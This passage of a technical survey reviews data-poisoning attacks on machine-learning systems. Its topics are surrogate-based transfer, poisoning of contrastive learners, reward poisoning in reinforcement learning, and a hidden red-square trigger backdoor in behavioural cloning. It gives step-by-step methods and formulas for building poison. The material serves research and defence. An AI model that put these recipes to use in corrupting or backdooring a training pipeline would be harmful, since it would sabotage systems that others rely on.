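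Alignment predicted how much of the white-box damage transferred. The best surrogates were generally those regularised like the victim, although strongly regularised logistic and ridge surrogates also transferred well to linear victims. A smooth, stable surrogate loss mattered less, and for support vector machines, surrogates with more variable losses even transferred better. In evasion attacks, which alter the inputs to a finished model, smoother surrogates transferred better. Demontis and colleagues explain this difference by arguing that the poisoning objective is already fairly stable for most classifiers, so alignment matters more.

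An attacker has difficulty measuring alignment because this requires the victim's gradient. Demontis and colleagues suggest estimating the victim's regularisation and training a surrogate to match.

For some pairs of learners, poison made on a surrogate did more damage than the white-box attack on the victim itself. Under the formula this should be impossible, because a cosine can't exceed 1. Demontis and colleagues attribute the result to the search for poison, which can get stuck when the loss is rugged and do better on a smoother surrogate.

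### Where the linear approximation fails

The formula assumes that the victim's loss rises in proportion to the size of the poison. This is reasonable when the changes are small, or when the loss has little curvature, as with a strongly regularised linear model. Curvature adds a second-order term, $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2 c$, where $c$ is the curvature of the victim's loss along the direction of the poison. In the example above, a curvature of $-4$ contributes $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.25 \times (-4) = -0.5$, so the victim's loss falls by 0.2 instead of rising by the predicted 0.3.

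A convex learner, such as regularised logistic regression, has a single best solution, which shifts smoothly as the data change. A deep network has many solutions, and a small change in the data can send training towards a different one. The gradient can't predict such a jump because it describes only small shifts around one solution.

Demontis and colleagues didn't use neural networks as surrogates for poisoning, and described poisoning them efficiently in this way as an open problem. They found that neural networks were fairly resistant to poison made on strongly regularised linear surrogates, and suggest that a large network can memorise a few odd images without changing how it classifies the rest. Later attacks on deep networks avoid this by altering every training image slightly.

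### When the victim's settings don't match

Even if the attacker guesses the right type of model, the victim may train it differently. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested this on a linear spam filter trained on the Enron email dataset. Their attacker added poisoned emails equal to 3% of the clean data, and the victim filtered out suspicious emails before training.

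They compared three attacks. The influence attack follows the gradient of the victim's test loss, as in the first-order account. The KKT attack, named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions that describe an optimum, picks a set of bad model parameters as a decoy, then solves for poison that would make training produce them. The min-max attack repeatedly adds whichever record the current model fits worst among those the decoy model fits well. When the attacker knew the victim's settings, the attacks raised the test error from 3% to 18.3%, 22.5% and 23.7% respectively.

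Koh and colleagues then computed the poison for a regularisation strength of 0.09 and varied the victim's strength from 0.009 to 0.9. When the victim used 0.009 and a filter that removes records far from their class average, the influence attack produced an error below 10%, while the min-max attack still produced 22%. The filter doesn't depend on the victim's parameters, so the difference came from training. This is likely because the influence attack relies more than the others on the details of one model's loss.

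Koh and colleagues also changed the victim's optimiser from an exact solution to a single pass through the data and, in a separate test, its loss function from hinge to logistic. All three attacks stayed effective against every filter except one, which trains a model on all the data, then discards the records that model fits badly. This filter greatly reduced the damage. The attacker had tried to keep the poison's loss low enough to pass, but had predicted that loss using the wrong model. A mismatch between the attacker's model and the victim's can therefore defeat an attack by causing a filter to remove the poison, even when the poison would have harmed the victim if left in.

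Demontis and colleagues found that strong regularisation protects a victim because it shrinks the gradient, but Koh and colleagues found that it generally increases the damage when the filter uses distance, because a heavily constrained model can't fit the poison without fitting the clean data worse. Demontis and colleagues recomputed the white-box poison for each victim, while Koh and colleagues kept the poison fixed. The attacks and datasets also differed, so these experiments don't show which difference explains the conflicting results.

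### When the victim learns in a different way

The victims in those experiments all learned from labels. Liu, Backes and Zhang (2023), in *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks*, asked what happens when the victim switches to contrastive learning. A contrastive learner makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping and recolouring it, and trains a network to give both copies similar internal representations. SimCLR, BYOL, MoCo and SimSiam use labels only after this stage, to fit a simple classifier on top of the network. Supervised contrastive learning also uses labels during the first stage, to group images of the same class.

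The dataset is CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so random guessing scores 10%. The attacker can change every training image, by at most 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel. The table gives percent accuracy on clean test images. The last column gives the highest accuracy among the six learners, which is the worst case for the attacker.

| Poison | Supervised | Supervised contrastive | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo | SimSiam | Highest |
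|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.59 | 94.75 | 91.18 | 92.00 | 91.43 | 90.59 | 94.75 |
| Error-minimising | 18.47 | 89.04 | 88.81 | 89.31 | 89.34 | 88.90 | 89.34 |
| Made on SimCLR | 93.80 | 94.21 | 38.70 | 87.34 | 78.68 | 39.06 | 94.21 |
| Made on BYOL | 93.72 | 94.07 | 47.17 | 53.79 | 38.41 | 33.01 | 94.07 |
| Alternating, two networks | 17.73 | 84.11 | 50.48 | 58.16 | 47.36 | 51.19 | 84.11 |
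| Alternating, shared network | 37.34 | 41.72 | 35.43 | 38.61 | 30.98 | 15.58 | 41.72 |

To make error-minimising poison, an attacker adjusts the images so that a supervised model's training loss falls. The noise becomes an easy clue to the label, and the model learns the clue instead of the picture. Clean test images don't contain the clue, so accuracy falls to 18.47%. SimCLR still reaches 88.81% because it doesn't use labels while it learns its representation, so the clue doesn't help it. Poison for a contrastive learner instead makes the two copies of an image easy to match. That noise is only weakly related to the label, so it barely affects a supervised learner.

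Supervised contrastive learning uses labels and still reaches 89.04% accuracy on error-minimising poison, so labels can't be the whole explanation. The image alterations in contrastive methods may also disrupt the noise. The strongest earlier attack in this comparison, by Wang, Zhu and Gao, starts from supervised poison and strengthens the image alterations used while making it. Under this attack, the highest accuracy is 48.61%.

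Transfer also varies among the contrastive methods. Poison made on SimCLR harms SimSiam about as much as it harms SimCLR, but leaves BYOL at 87.34% accuracy. Poison made on BYOL lowers SimCLR to 47.17%. SimCLR's poison does 12% as much damage to BYOL as BYOL's own poison does, while BYOL's poison does 84% as much damage to SimCLR as SimCLR's own. Under the cosine rule these shares would be equal, because the angle between two gradients is the same in both directions. The comparison isn't a strict test of the rule, because these attacks limit the largest pixel change and don't directly maximise the victim's test error. But it is a good reason not to expect one angle to describe transfer between deep networks.

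### Alternating between two ways of learning

Liu and colleagues make transferable poison by alternating between the two kinds of training. In each round, the attacker:

1. trains a network contrastively on the poisoned images;
2. adjusts the poison to lower the contrastive loss further;
3. trains the network with labels;
4. adjusts the poison to lower the supervised loss further.

The contrastive steps use a general loss that pulls copies of one image together and pushes different images apart, so that the poison doesn't depend on the details of SimCLR or BYOL. The supervised and contrastive steps share the whole network except its last layer.

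The method depends on sharing the network. The highest accuracy is 84.11% with two separate networks and 41.72% with a shared one. Liu and colleagues explain that when the networks are unrelated, noise made for one acts like random noise on the other. In the first-order account, this means the two directions are nearly perpendicular. A shared network pushes the attacker towards noise that affects both kinds of training.

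The alternating poison transfers better but harms the supervised learner less, leaving it at 37.34% accuracy, about twice its accuracy under error-minimising poison.

The 41.72% figure comes from supervised contrastive learning, which the attacker didn't use to make the poison, so it's evidence that the poison transfers to a new learner. The attacker made the poison on one network architecture, ResNet-18, and when the victims used four other architectures, the highest accuracies were between 42.60% and 44.93%. Still, the worst case covers only six learners, all tested on the same images. The attack also depends on poisoning the entire dataset, because accuracy rises sharply once the victim has some clean images.

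*Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026), a more recent paper on recommender systems, also uses a space of possible victim models instead of a single fixed surrogate. The attacker searches this space for the model that the poison currently harms least, then improves the poison against that model.

### Pretrained victims and other recent tests

Liu and colleagues trained their victim models on CIFAR-10 from scratch. In practice, developers often fine-tune a network already trained on a larger dataset, such as ImageNet. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Priors Backfire* that this pretraining weakens many attacks. A pretrained ResNet-18 scored 84.10% after fine-tuning on clean CIFAR-10 images and 61.82% after fine-tuning on error-minimising poison. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the same attack lowered ResNet-18's score by only 0.2 points but lowered VGG-11's by about 25.

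Li and colleagues argue that a pretrained network already recognises useful features, so it can connect pictures with labels without relying on the noise. To test this, they gradually replaced the pretrained layers with random ones, and the poison became more effective. Transferable Unlearnable Examples, one of the attacks they compared, was designed to work on both supervised and contrastive learners, but it left the pretrained ResNet-18 at 82.72%, close to its clean score. Designing poison to transfer between training methods evidently doesn't make it transfer to a victim with different starting weights.

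Victims often freeze some pretrained layers and train only the rest. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested how the choice of frozen layers changes a poison's effect. A ResNet-18 trained on error-minimising poison reached 64.93% accuracy with the first two of its four blocks frozen, compared with 18.47% when trained from scratch. The 18.47% matches Liu and colleagues' result to two decimal places, so it may be reused rather than measured independently. Under another attack, accuracy was 79.27% with the first two blocks frozen but only 12.41% with the last two frozen. Wang and colleagues conclude that the early layers filter out noise that doesn't resemble natural image features.

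Wang and colleagues tried making the poison on a pretrained surrogate, but it worked poorly on victims with different pretrained weights. They propose noise that the early layers process like real image content. Li and colleagues instead train the surrogate on correctly labeled images, then adjust each class's noise so that it makes the surrogate misclassify images from other classes. Their attack lowered the accuracy of the pretrained ResNet-18 to 14.40%, and that of three other pretrained networks to between 14.82% and 22.14%. But they describe the noise as shared within each class, and Liu and colleagues avoided such noise because a victim can remove it by averaging the images in a class.

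Architecture can still matter when victims train from scratch. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) finds that several well-known attacks made using ResNet-18 work on modern deep networks but poorly on shallow ones such as LeNet-5. The paper's own attack left victims with the lowest accuracy on every architecture tested.

### Poisoned rewards and a surrogate with another seed

In offline reinforcement learning, Yu and colleagues computed reward poison on a CQL surrogate with a different random seed. The poison takes effect only when the victim fine-tunes its policy. For the simulated robots, the victim fine-tunes with soft actor-critic (SAC), which gathers new experience and lacks CQL's pessimism.

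A toy example from Yu and colleagues shows why the damage comes late. A victim can choose among 11 actions, of which the dataset covers three. If the poison raises the estimated value of every action by the same amount, the action with the highest estimate doesn't change, so the victim performs normally after offline training. Once it starts acting, it tries the actions in the dataset and corrects their values downwards. The other actions still have inflated values, so they now look best, and the victim tries them.

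The attacker therefore doesn't have to simulate the fine-tuning. The attack only raises the surrogate's value estimates for randomly chosen actions, while a term from CQL's training objective keeps offline performance normal. In principle, the attack could work on any fine-tuning algorithm that relies on the inflated values, although Yu and colleagues leave other algorithms to future work.

A simpler attack that adds the same amount to every reward it changes served as a baseline to check that the surrogate was useful. On Frozen Lake, with an average change of 0.1 per reward, the simpler attack left the return above 0.45 during fine-tuning, compared with 0.3 for the surrogate-based poison. On Walker2d, the surrogate-based poison reduced the return from 3,800 to 2,500, while returns fluctuated between 3,200 and 4,000 both under the simpler attack and without poisoning.

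Based on the figures in the previous section, the surrogate-based poison did about 88% of the white-box damage on Frozen Lake and 40% on Hopper. If the first-order account held exactly and the budget were Euclidean, these ratios would equal the cosines between the two learners' gradients. Yu and colleagues instead limit the average and the largest change, and each result averages only five runs, so the numbers are approximate. A surrogate that runs a different algorithm from the victim could easily do worse than one that differs only in its seed.

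## How can an attack be designed for learners the attacker does not know?

An attacker who designs poison using a surrogate is guessing what the victim is like, and the poison usually works less well when the guess is wrong. The attacker can avoid guessing by relying on the fact that all competent learners search for the policy that earns the most under the rewards they see. If the attacker changes the rewards so that a bad policy earns the most, any competent learner should find that policy. The attacker doesn't need to know how the learner works, and better learners are easier to mislead because they are more likely to find the bad policy.

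Researchers developed much of this strategy for online learning, where the victim gathers its own experience and the attacker changes each reward just before the victim receives it.

### Learners that make few mistakes

*Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the victim is a "no-regret" learner. Such a learner may keep making mistakes throughout training, but their share of its steps shrinks toward zero. For example, if the number of mistakes equalled the square root of the number of steps, the learner would make 100 in its first 10,000 steps (1%) and 1,000 in its first million (0.1%).

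To make the victim follow a target policy, $\pi^\dagger$, the attacker lowers the rewards of all other actions until the target is the best policy by a margin $\varepsilon$, and leaves the rewards of the target's actions unchanged. Every departure from the target then counts as a mistake, and a no-regret learner makes few mistakes. The average change to the rewards is also small, because the attacker changes a reward only when the learner departs from the target. If the largest penalty is 3 and the learner departs on 1,000 of 100,000 steps, the average change is at most 0.03 per step.

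Rakhsha and colleagues set the penalty for taking a non-target action $a$ in state $s$ at

$$\max\left(0,\; Q^{\dagger}(s,a) - V^{\dagger}(s) + \frac{\varepsilon}{\mu(s)}\right).$$

Here $Q^\dagger$ and $V^\dagger$ are values under the target policy, so $Q^\dagger(s,a) - V^\dagger(s)$ is what the learner would gain by taking $a$ once and then returning to the target policy. The term $\mu(s)$ is the share of time the learner spends in $s$ if it always takes $a$ there. Rarely visited states need a larger penalty, because a mistake there has little effect on the overall return. If $a$ is worth 12, the target action is worth 10, the margin is 0.1 and the share of time is 5%, the penalty is $(12 - 10) + 0.1/0.05 = 4$.

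The formula doesn't depend on the victim's algorithm, but the attacker has to know the environment to compute the values. Rakhsha and colleagues' black-box attack, U2, removes this requirement. It works when many learners train one after another in the same environment, because the attacker can use the early ones to explore. The attacker replaces each of their rewards with 0 or 1, with equal probability. This makes all actions equally good, but a learner can't find that out without trying them all. A competent learner must also succeed in a nearly identical environment where one action in one state is slightly better, and it would fail there if it neglected that action. The early learners therefore try every action in every state often enough for the attacker to estimate the environment.

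The attacker then works out which environments are consistent with the observations and sets a penalty large enough for all of them. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that U2 is nearly as efficient as the white-box attack when there are many learners and each trains for long enough. The proof covers only environments with finitely many states and actions, and it assumes that the learners rarely fail. With 100 states and four actions, each learner's chance of failing to find a near-optimal policy must be below 1 in 3,200.

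### Deep learners and random policies

Deep reinforcement learning involves too many states for these calculations. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) keeps the assumption of competence but doesn't try to compute the best poison. Its attacker knows neither the algorithm nor the environment, and builds false rewards around a randomly generated policy. The attacker penalises the learner either whenever it acts like this policy (an "action evasion" attack) or whenever it acts differently (an "action inducing" attack).

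Xu, Zeng and Singh use mazes to explain when each attack works. Suppose the route to the exit has ten crossroads, each with one correct direction out of four. The random policy picks the correct direction at one or more crossroads with a probability of $1 - 0.75^{10}$, or about 94%. Action evasion teaches the learner to avoid that direction, so the learner will probably never reach the exit. If the maze has no walls, the learner can take a short detour to avoid any forbidden direction. Action inducing does more harm there, because it teaches the learner to follow arbitrary directions, which are unlikely to lead to the exit.

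Xu, Zeng and Singh tested both attacks on eight simulated tasks and six deep learning algorithms, with the attacker changing between 0.5% and 20% of the rewards. Both attacks usually did more damage than adding a fixed amount to rewards at random times. Which attack did more damage varied. Evasion did much more against one algorithm on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, while inducing did more against another on MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. The attacks failed in a few cases, such as against a deep Q-learning variant on a spacecraft-landing task. They suggest that this learner may not have been competent in the sense they assume.

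Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replace the random policy with a target of the attacker's choice. Their "adaptive target attack" subtracts a penalty that grows with the distance from the target action:

$$\hat R(s,a) = R(s,a) - \Delta \, d\big(a, \pi^\dagger(s)\big).$$

The distance $d$ runs from 0 to 1, and $\Delta$ is the largest penalty. The attacker can subtract the penalty without knowing the true reward function $R$. Suppose that, except with probability $p$, the learner's actions are on average within $\delta$ of the best ones. Then the expected total change to the rewards over $T$ steps is at most $(\delta + p)\,T\Delta$. One MountainCar test used $\Delta = 3$ and $T = 240{,}000$. If $\delta + p$ is 0.05, the bound is 36,000, whereas changing every reward by 3 would add up to 720,000.

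The bound assumes that the target is the best policy under the false rewards. An attacker who doesn't know the true rewards can't check this, and in the experiments the attack failed when the penalty was too small. The bound also assumes that the learner can still learn from the false rewards, which Xu and Singh support with their experiments. This matters because even a competent learner may never find the target if the penalty doesn't indicate which direction to move in. One of their comparison attacks has this problem because it subtracts the same amount from the reward for every action outside a small region around the target, and it did much less well on HalfCheetah.

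In the journal version, *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Singh (2025) describe the attack as universal against any efficient learner. In this online setting, the attacker decides in advance on a single rule for changing rewards, but the poisoned data still depend on what the learner does. In an offline setting, the attacker can apply such a rule to every recorded reward and release one finished dataset.

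### Making the target best whatever the others do

*Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker who poisons a dataset from which several agents learn at once. The attacker assumes only that an agent with a dominant action, one that is its best choice whatever the other agents do, will take it. The attacker therefore changes the recorded rewards until every target action is dominant.

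In one example, two players each choose between actions 1 and 2. The table gives player A's rewards, then player B's.

| | B takes action 1 | B takes action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes action 1** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **A takes action 2** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Action 1 is dominant for both players, so an attacker who wants them to take it doesn't need to change the data. An attacker who treated each player separately would miss this, seeing only that A earned 3 or 1 from action 1 and 2 or 0 from action 2. If B happened to take action 2 in 90% of the records where A took action 1, and action 1 in 90% of the others, A's average rewards would be 1.2 for action 1 and 1.8 for action 2. The attacker would then change the data to correct a difference that doesn't matter to players who can see each other's actions.

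The attacker also has to allow for uncertainty, because some learners are optimistic about actions with few records and others are pessimistic. Wu and colleagues cover both by making the target dominant in every game that is plausible given the data. They put an interval around each average reward, then raise the bottom of the target's interval above the top of every alternative's. Suppose the target averages 5, an alternative averages 4, each interval extends by 1 in both directions and the required margin is 0.1. The target already has the higher average, but the attacker still has to close a gap of $(4 + 1) - (5 - 1) + 0.1 = 1.1$. With wide enough intervals, this method would have worked on the pessimistic learner that the fitted poison failed to mislead in the earlier example with 100 records of staying and one of moving.

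Finding the smallest change to the data that works is still a linear program, so standard software can solve it. But assuming so little about the agents can make the required change large. For some datasets, the minimum change grows in proportion to $nA^{n-1}$, where $n$ is the number of agents and $A$ is the number of actions each can take. With three actions, this factor is 6 for two agents and 405 for five.

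The attack also requires a record of every combination of actions in every state. Wu and colleagues prove that if even one combination is missing, the attacker can't control some learners. For instance, an optimistic learner could assume that the missing combination gives the maximum reward.

*Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (2023) uses a weaker condition for two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Each target action only has to be the best response to the other player's target action, provided that the poisoned game has no other equilibrium. But the attacker must assume that the victims compute equilibria. The paper claims that the attack would succeed on most offline multi-agent learners proposed so far.

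### Replacing full coverage with pessimism

No dataset can contain every action of a robot whose joints move continuously, so an attack on such data needs a different assumption. Xu and colleagues assume that the victim is pessimistic, meaning it avoids whatever the data don't cover, so the attacker can ignore every policy without support in the dataset. Their class of learners excludes algorithms that disregard the data, because including them would make the universal problem trivial.

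Let $\Pi$ be the set of supported policies and $J(\pi)$ the true return of policy $\pi$. A learner belongs to the class if the policy $\pi_A$ that it learns from clean data satisfies

$$J(\pi_A) \ge \max_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi) - \delta.$$

The tolerance $\delta$ allows for imperfect learning. If the best supported policy earns 100 and $\delta$ is 5, a learner in the class earns at least 95.

The attacker invents a false reward function, $\hat R$, and replaces each recorded reward $r_i$ with $\hat R(s_i, a_i)$. The recorded states and actions stay the same, so the set of supported policies doesn't change. The poisoned dataset is exactly what someone would have collected in an environment whose true reward function was $\hat R$. A learner in the class should therefore come within $\delta$ of the best supported policy under the false rewards.

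Write $\hat J(\pi)$ for the return of $\pi$ under the false rewards. Xu and colleagues prove that the victim's true return is at most

$$\max\Big\{ J(\pi) \;:\; \pi \in \Pi,\;\; \hat J(\pi) \ge \max_{\pi' \in \Pi} \hat J(\pi') - \delta \Big\}.$$

The attacker lists the policies that look nearly best under the false rewards and finds the highest true return among them, which is the most that any learner in the class can achieve.

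### A worked example

Suppose the dataset supports three policies, the tolerance is 5, and the attacker wants to keep the victim's true return below 50.

| Policy | True return | Poisoned return |
|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 40 |
| Y | 60 | 45 |
| Z | 10 | 55 |

The highest poisoned return is 55, so a learner in the class can pick any policy with a poisoned return of at least 50. Only Z qualifies, so every learner in the class ends up with a true return of 10, regardless of how it works internally.

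If the attacker has a smaller budget and can raise Z only to 48, the cut-off falls to 43 and Y qualifies as well as Z. Some learners will still pick Z and earn 10, but others may pick Y and earn 60, which is above the ceiling. The attack is therefore no longer universal, though it may well succeed in a test on one learner.

Here, a policy is bad if its true return is below the ceiling, and good otherwise. Xu and colleagues state that the attack succeeds on the whole class if some bad policy beats every good policy by more than $\delta$ under the false rewards. In the example, Z needs a poisoned return above 50 to beat Y by more than 5.

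They also give a weaker condition that any successful attack must meet, in which the bad policy's return may be up to $\delta$ below those of the good policies. For Z, this means a poisoned return above 40. At 48, Z meets the weaker condition but not the stronger one, so whether the attack succeeds depends on the learner. An attacker who must succeed against every learner in the class needs the stronger condition.

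The condition also shows how much the attacker has to change. To put a bad policy $\pi_1$ far enough above a good policy $\pi_2$, the poison must shift their relative returns by more than

$$J(\pi_2) - J(\pi_1) + \delta.$$

Z has to gain more than 95 on X and more than 55 on Y. When Z's poisoned return is 55, Z has gained 45, X has lost 60 and Y has lost 15, so Z gains 105 on X and 60 on Y. If Z's poisoned return is only 48, those gains fall to 98 and 53. The weaker attack still moves Z past X, the best policy, but fails because Z stays below Y, the mediocre one. The attacker therefore has to suppress every supported policy above the ceiling, including those that a victim would never choose on clean data.

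### Why random changes do so little

An attacker with an unlimited budget could flip the sign of every reward. The best supported policy under the false rewards would then be the worst under the true ones, and every learner in the class would come within $\delta$ of the lowest possible return. But this changes every non-zero reward by twice its size.

Studies of robust offline learning often use a simpler attack that flips the sign of a random share of the rewards. The assumption about learners explains why this attack is weak. If the attacker flips 30% of the rewards, an action's average reward falls from $r$ to $0.7r - 0.3r = 0.4r$. All returns shrink by the same factor, so their order stays the same. In the example, X, Y and Z would have poisoned returns of 40, 24 and 4, and every learner would still pick X. At 45%, the returns would be 10, 6 and 1, which puts Y within the tolerance. The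 order reverses only when the attacker flips more than half of the rewards. This fits Xu and colleagues' observation that learners usually do almost as well as on clean data when the attacker flips less than half.

Xu and colleagues adapt two random-policy attacks from online learning to offline data as baselines, called "random policy invert" and "random policy promote". Judging by the names, inverting corresponds to action evasion and promoting to action inducing. These attacks have a different weakness. A random policy rarely has much support in a dataset, so a pessimistic learner would avoid most of its actions whatever their rewards. The attacker would do better to use the budget on policies that the victim might learn.

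### How the policy contrast attack builds the poison

The attacker can't calculate the returns of every supported policy, because that would require knowing the environment. The policy contrast attack instead trains a learner of its own to find a few policies that matter:

1. Flip the sign of every reward in a copy of the dataset and train on it. The result is the bad policy, $\pi_1$. If the attacker's learner belongs to the class, $\pi_1$ is within $\delta$ of the worst supported policy.
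2. Train on the original rewards to get a good policy. Lower the reward of every recorded action close to that policy's choice, then train again to get a different good policy. Repeat until there are $K$ of them.
3. In the dataset to be released, raise the rewards of recorded actions close to the bad policy's choices, and lower the rewards of those close to the choices of any good policy.

Two actions are close if they are at most $d$ apart. If an action is close to the bad policy's choice, at distance $x$, the attacker adds a bonus of $\Delta_1(1 - x/d)$ to the recorded reward. With $\Delta_1 = 4$ and $d = 0.5$, an action at distance 0.2 gains 2.4, so a reward of 1 becomes 3.4. The bonus shrinks gradually with distance to help the victim find the bad policy, an idea from Xu and Singh's online attack. If an action is close to a good policy's choice, the attacker replaces the recorded reward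 with $-\Delta_2$. This penalty doesn't need to be gradual, because the victim only has to learn something other than a good policy. An action close to both the bad policy's choice and a good policy's choice gets the bonus.

The attacker chooses $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ to reach the limit on single changes, and $d$ to reach the limit on total change. A larger radius affects more records.

Step 2 repeats the training because, in the example, the victim could fall back on Y if the attacker suppressed only X. Xu and colleagues prove that if a supported policy stays further than $d$ from all the good policies in every state, its true return is at most slightly above that of the last good policy found. But the proof doesn't cover a policy that copies a good policy in some states and departs from it in others. Such a policy avoids some of the penalties and could still perform well. In their experiments,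 varying the number of good policies between 3 and 15 made little difference, and the main tests used 5.

The attack was much less effective when the attacker only rewarded the bad policy or only suppressed the good ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that suppression alone leaves some good policies undiscovered. They suggest that rewarding the bad policy alone may give it the highest poisoned return, but the victim may still not learn it.

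### Where the argument is weakest

That explanation points to a gap in the theory. Xu and colleagues define the class by how well learners do on clean data, but the proof assumes they do equally well on poisoned data. The false rewards can be harder to learn from because they switch between bonuses, penalties and original values. If that difficulty raised the tolerance from 5 to 12 in the original example, the cut-off would fall from 50 to 43. Y would qualify again, and the guaranteed ceiling would rise from 10 to 60. Some offline learners produce good policies even from entirely wrong rewards on certain datasets, so doing well on clean data doesn't show that a learner responds to rewards as the proof requires.

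The definition of the class also omits a condition that the proof depends on. The inequality sets a minimum return but doesn't require the learned policy to be a supported one. The surrounding text makes clear that Xu and colleagues intend this requirement. Without it, a victim could pick an unsupported policy with high returns under both the true and the false rewards.

Real algorithms also enforce pessimism in different ways, so they may differ in which policies they count as supported. The assumption allows each algorithm its own tolerance and set of supported policies, while the theorem uses a single tolerance and a single set for the whole class. An attack that promotes a bad policy works only on learners that count that policy as supported. Suppose one learner in the example treats Z as too poorly covered to use. It then compares only X and Y, whose poisoned returns of 40 and 45 are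 within 5 of each other, and ends up with a true return of 60 or 100.

The theorem gives a condition that the false rewards must meet, but the attacker can't check whether they do. So even if the assumption holds exactly, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the policy contrast attack will work. Xu and colleagues note that the attacker can build the poison without relying on the assumption. The evidence for the attack is therefore mostly experimental.

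Although the attack is called black-box, the poison still depends on a surrogate, which the attacker has to train six times when there are five good policies. The surrogate doesn't have to resemble the victim closely, because the attacker uses it only to find policies and never needs its gradients. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the attacker and the victim always use different algorithms. The attacker also needs the victim's full training dataset, which rules out someone who contributes only part of the data.

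The budget symbols also vary in meaning. In the policy contrast attack, $B$ is the largest single change, although the formula for the universal problem writes it as a count. If an attacker flips 1,000 rewards from 1 to −1, $B$ is 2 under the first definition and 1,000 under the second. In Xu, Zeng and Singh's online attacks, $B$ is again the largest change, but $C$ is the number of changed steps rather than the sum of the changes. The values of $C$ in the two papers therefore aren't directly comparable, even though both come from the same research group.

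### The learner that ignores rewards

Behavioural cloning ignores rewards, so none of these attacks can affect it. A victim who suspected reward poisoning could switch to it, but the learner would then imitate all the behaviour in the dataset, including the bad. This is a small loss if experts produced the recordings and a large one if most of them came from poor policies.

A learner that ignores rewards is still vulnerable to other kinds of poison. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in recordings of a car-racing game. The policy takes each moment as a 96-by-96-pixel image and chooses among five actions, including acceleration. The attacker added a 3-by-3-pixel red square to the corner of some images in which the driver was accelerating, but left the recorded actions unchanged, so each poisoned record still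 shows a real situation and the action the driver took.

Poisoning 5% of the accelerating images, or about 2.3% of the dataset, made the policy accelerate 96% of the time when the red square appeared, compared with 31% for a policy trained on clean data. Without the square, the poisoned policy scored 839, almost the same as the clean policy's 841, so ordinary testing wouldn't have revealed the backdoor. A square of random noise, which is harder to notice, made the policy accelerate 80% of the time.

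The damage depended on when the attacker used the trigger. Using it 100 times at random moments lowered the average score only from 833 to 795, since accelerating is often harmless. When Kalra and colleagues instead used it 100 times at moments when the policy was nearly certain of some other action, such as turning into a sharp bend, the average score fell to about −4,700, although scores varied widely between runs. For the noise square, the same timing lowered the score from 858 to 577.

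This attack also exploits an ability the learner needs. To copy actions, a learner has to find image features that predict them, and the red square predicts acceleration perfectly. Kalra and colleagues argue that any model trained on the data is therefore likely to learn this association. They tested this on one game, with one type of convolutional network as the victim.

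## What have tests on the D4RL benchmark shown about transfer between algorithms?

Xu and colleagues measured the damage the policy contrast attack does to real learners by training several of them on poisoned datasets from D4RL, a benchmark also used for several of the attacks described so far.

### The datasets and the score

D4RL is a public collection of offline datasets for tasks such as steering through mazes, operating a kitchen with a robot arm and driving a simulated car. Poisoning experiments mostly use three robots in a physics simulator called MuJoCo: HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. *Uncertainty-driven Trajectory Truncation for Data Augmentation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists five types of dataset for each robot:

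- random, from a policy that acts at random;
- medium, from a policy that stopped training early;
- medium-replay, the experience gathered while training a policy up to the medium level;
- medium-expert, an equal mixture of medium and expert data;
- expert, from a fully trained policy.

Returns differ greatly between robots, so the benchmark's original paper, *D4RL* (2020), rescales them:

$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}.$$

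The random return is the average return over 100 episodes of an agent that picks its actions uniformly at random. All datasets for the same robot use the same random and expert returns. For HalfCheetah, *Peng's Q($\lambda$) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a random return of −280.18 and an expert return of 12,135, so a policy with a return of 5,000 scores 42.5. A policy scores above 100 if it beats the expert and below 0 if it does worse than random actions.

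That 2026 paper still evaluates its method on D4RL. Newer resources include Minari, a library of offline datasets in a common format, and OGBench, a benchmark for policies that must reach a specified goal. The tests below all use D4RL, so their results may not carry over to these newer resources.

### The policy contrast attack on six datasets

Xu and colleagues tested six combinations of dataset and victim, with five random seeds each, and recorded the score of the final policy. The attacker and the victim always used different algorithms. For example, the attacker used IQL when the victim used TD3+BC on HalfCheetah medium-expert.

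The attacker's budget, $C$, limited the total change to the rewards and equaled the change needed to flip the sign of 30% of them. Flipping a reward's sign changes it by twice its absolute value, so $C$ was 0.6 times the sum of all absolute rewards. If the average absolute reward is 3, the attacker can change every reward by 1.8.

The three baselines (random inversion, random policy invert and random policy promote) had the same nominal budget. Xu and colleagues also trained each victim on fully inverted rewards. This takes more than three times the total budget and gives a rough idea of the most damage false rewards can do.

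| Dataset and victim | Clean | All rewards inverted | Policy contrast | Random policy invert | Random policy promote | 30% of rewards inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium-expert, TD3+BC | 91.0 | 13.1 | 76.2 | 81.3 | 89.0 | 89.8 |
| Hopper medium-expert, TD3+BC | 105.9 | 16.9 | 82.1 | 97.4 | 88.2 | 99.8 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay, IQL | 44.3 | 1.1 | 37.8 | 43.9 | 1.7 | 43.5 |
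| Walker2d medium, CQL | 81.8 | 67.7 | 73.1 | 80.1 | 77.5 | 77.4 |
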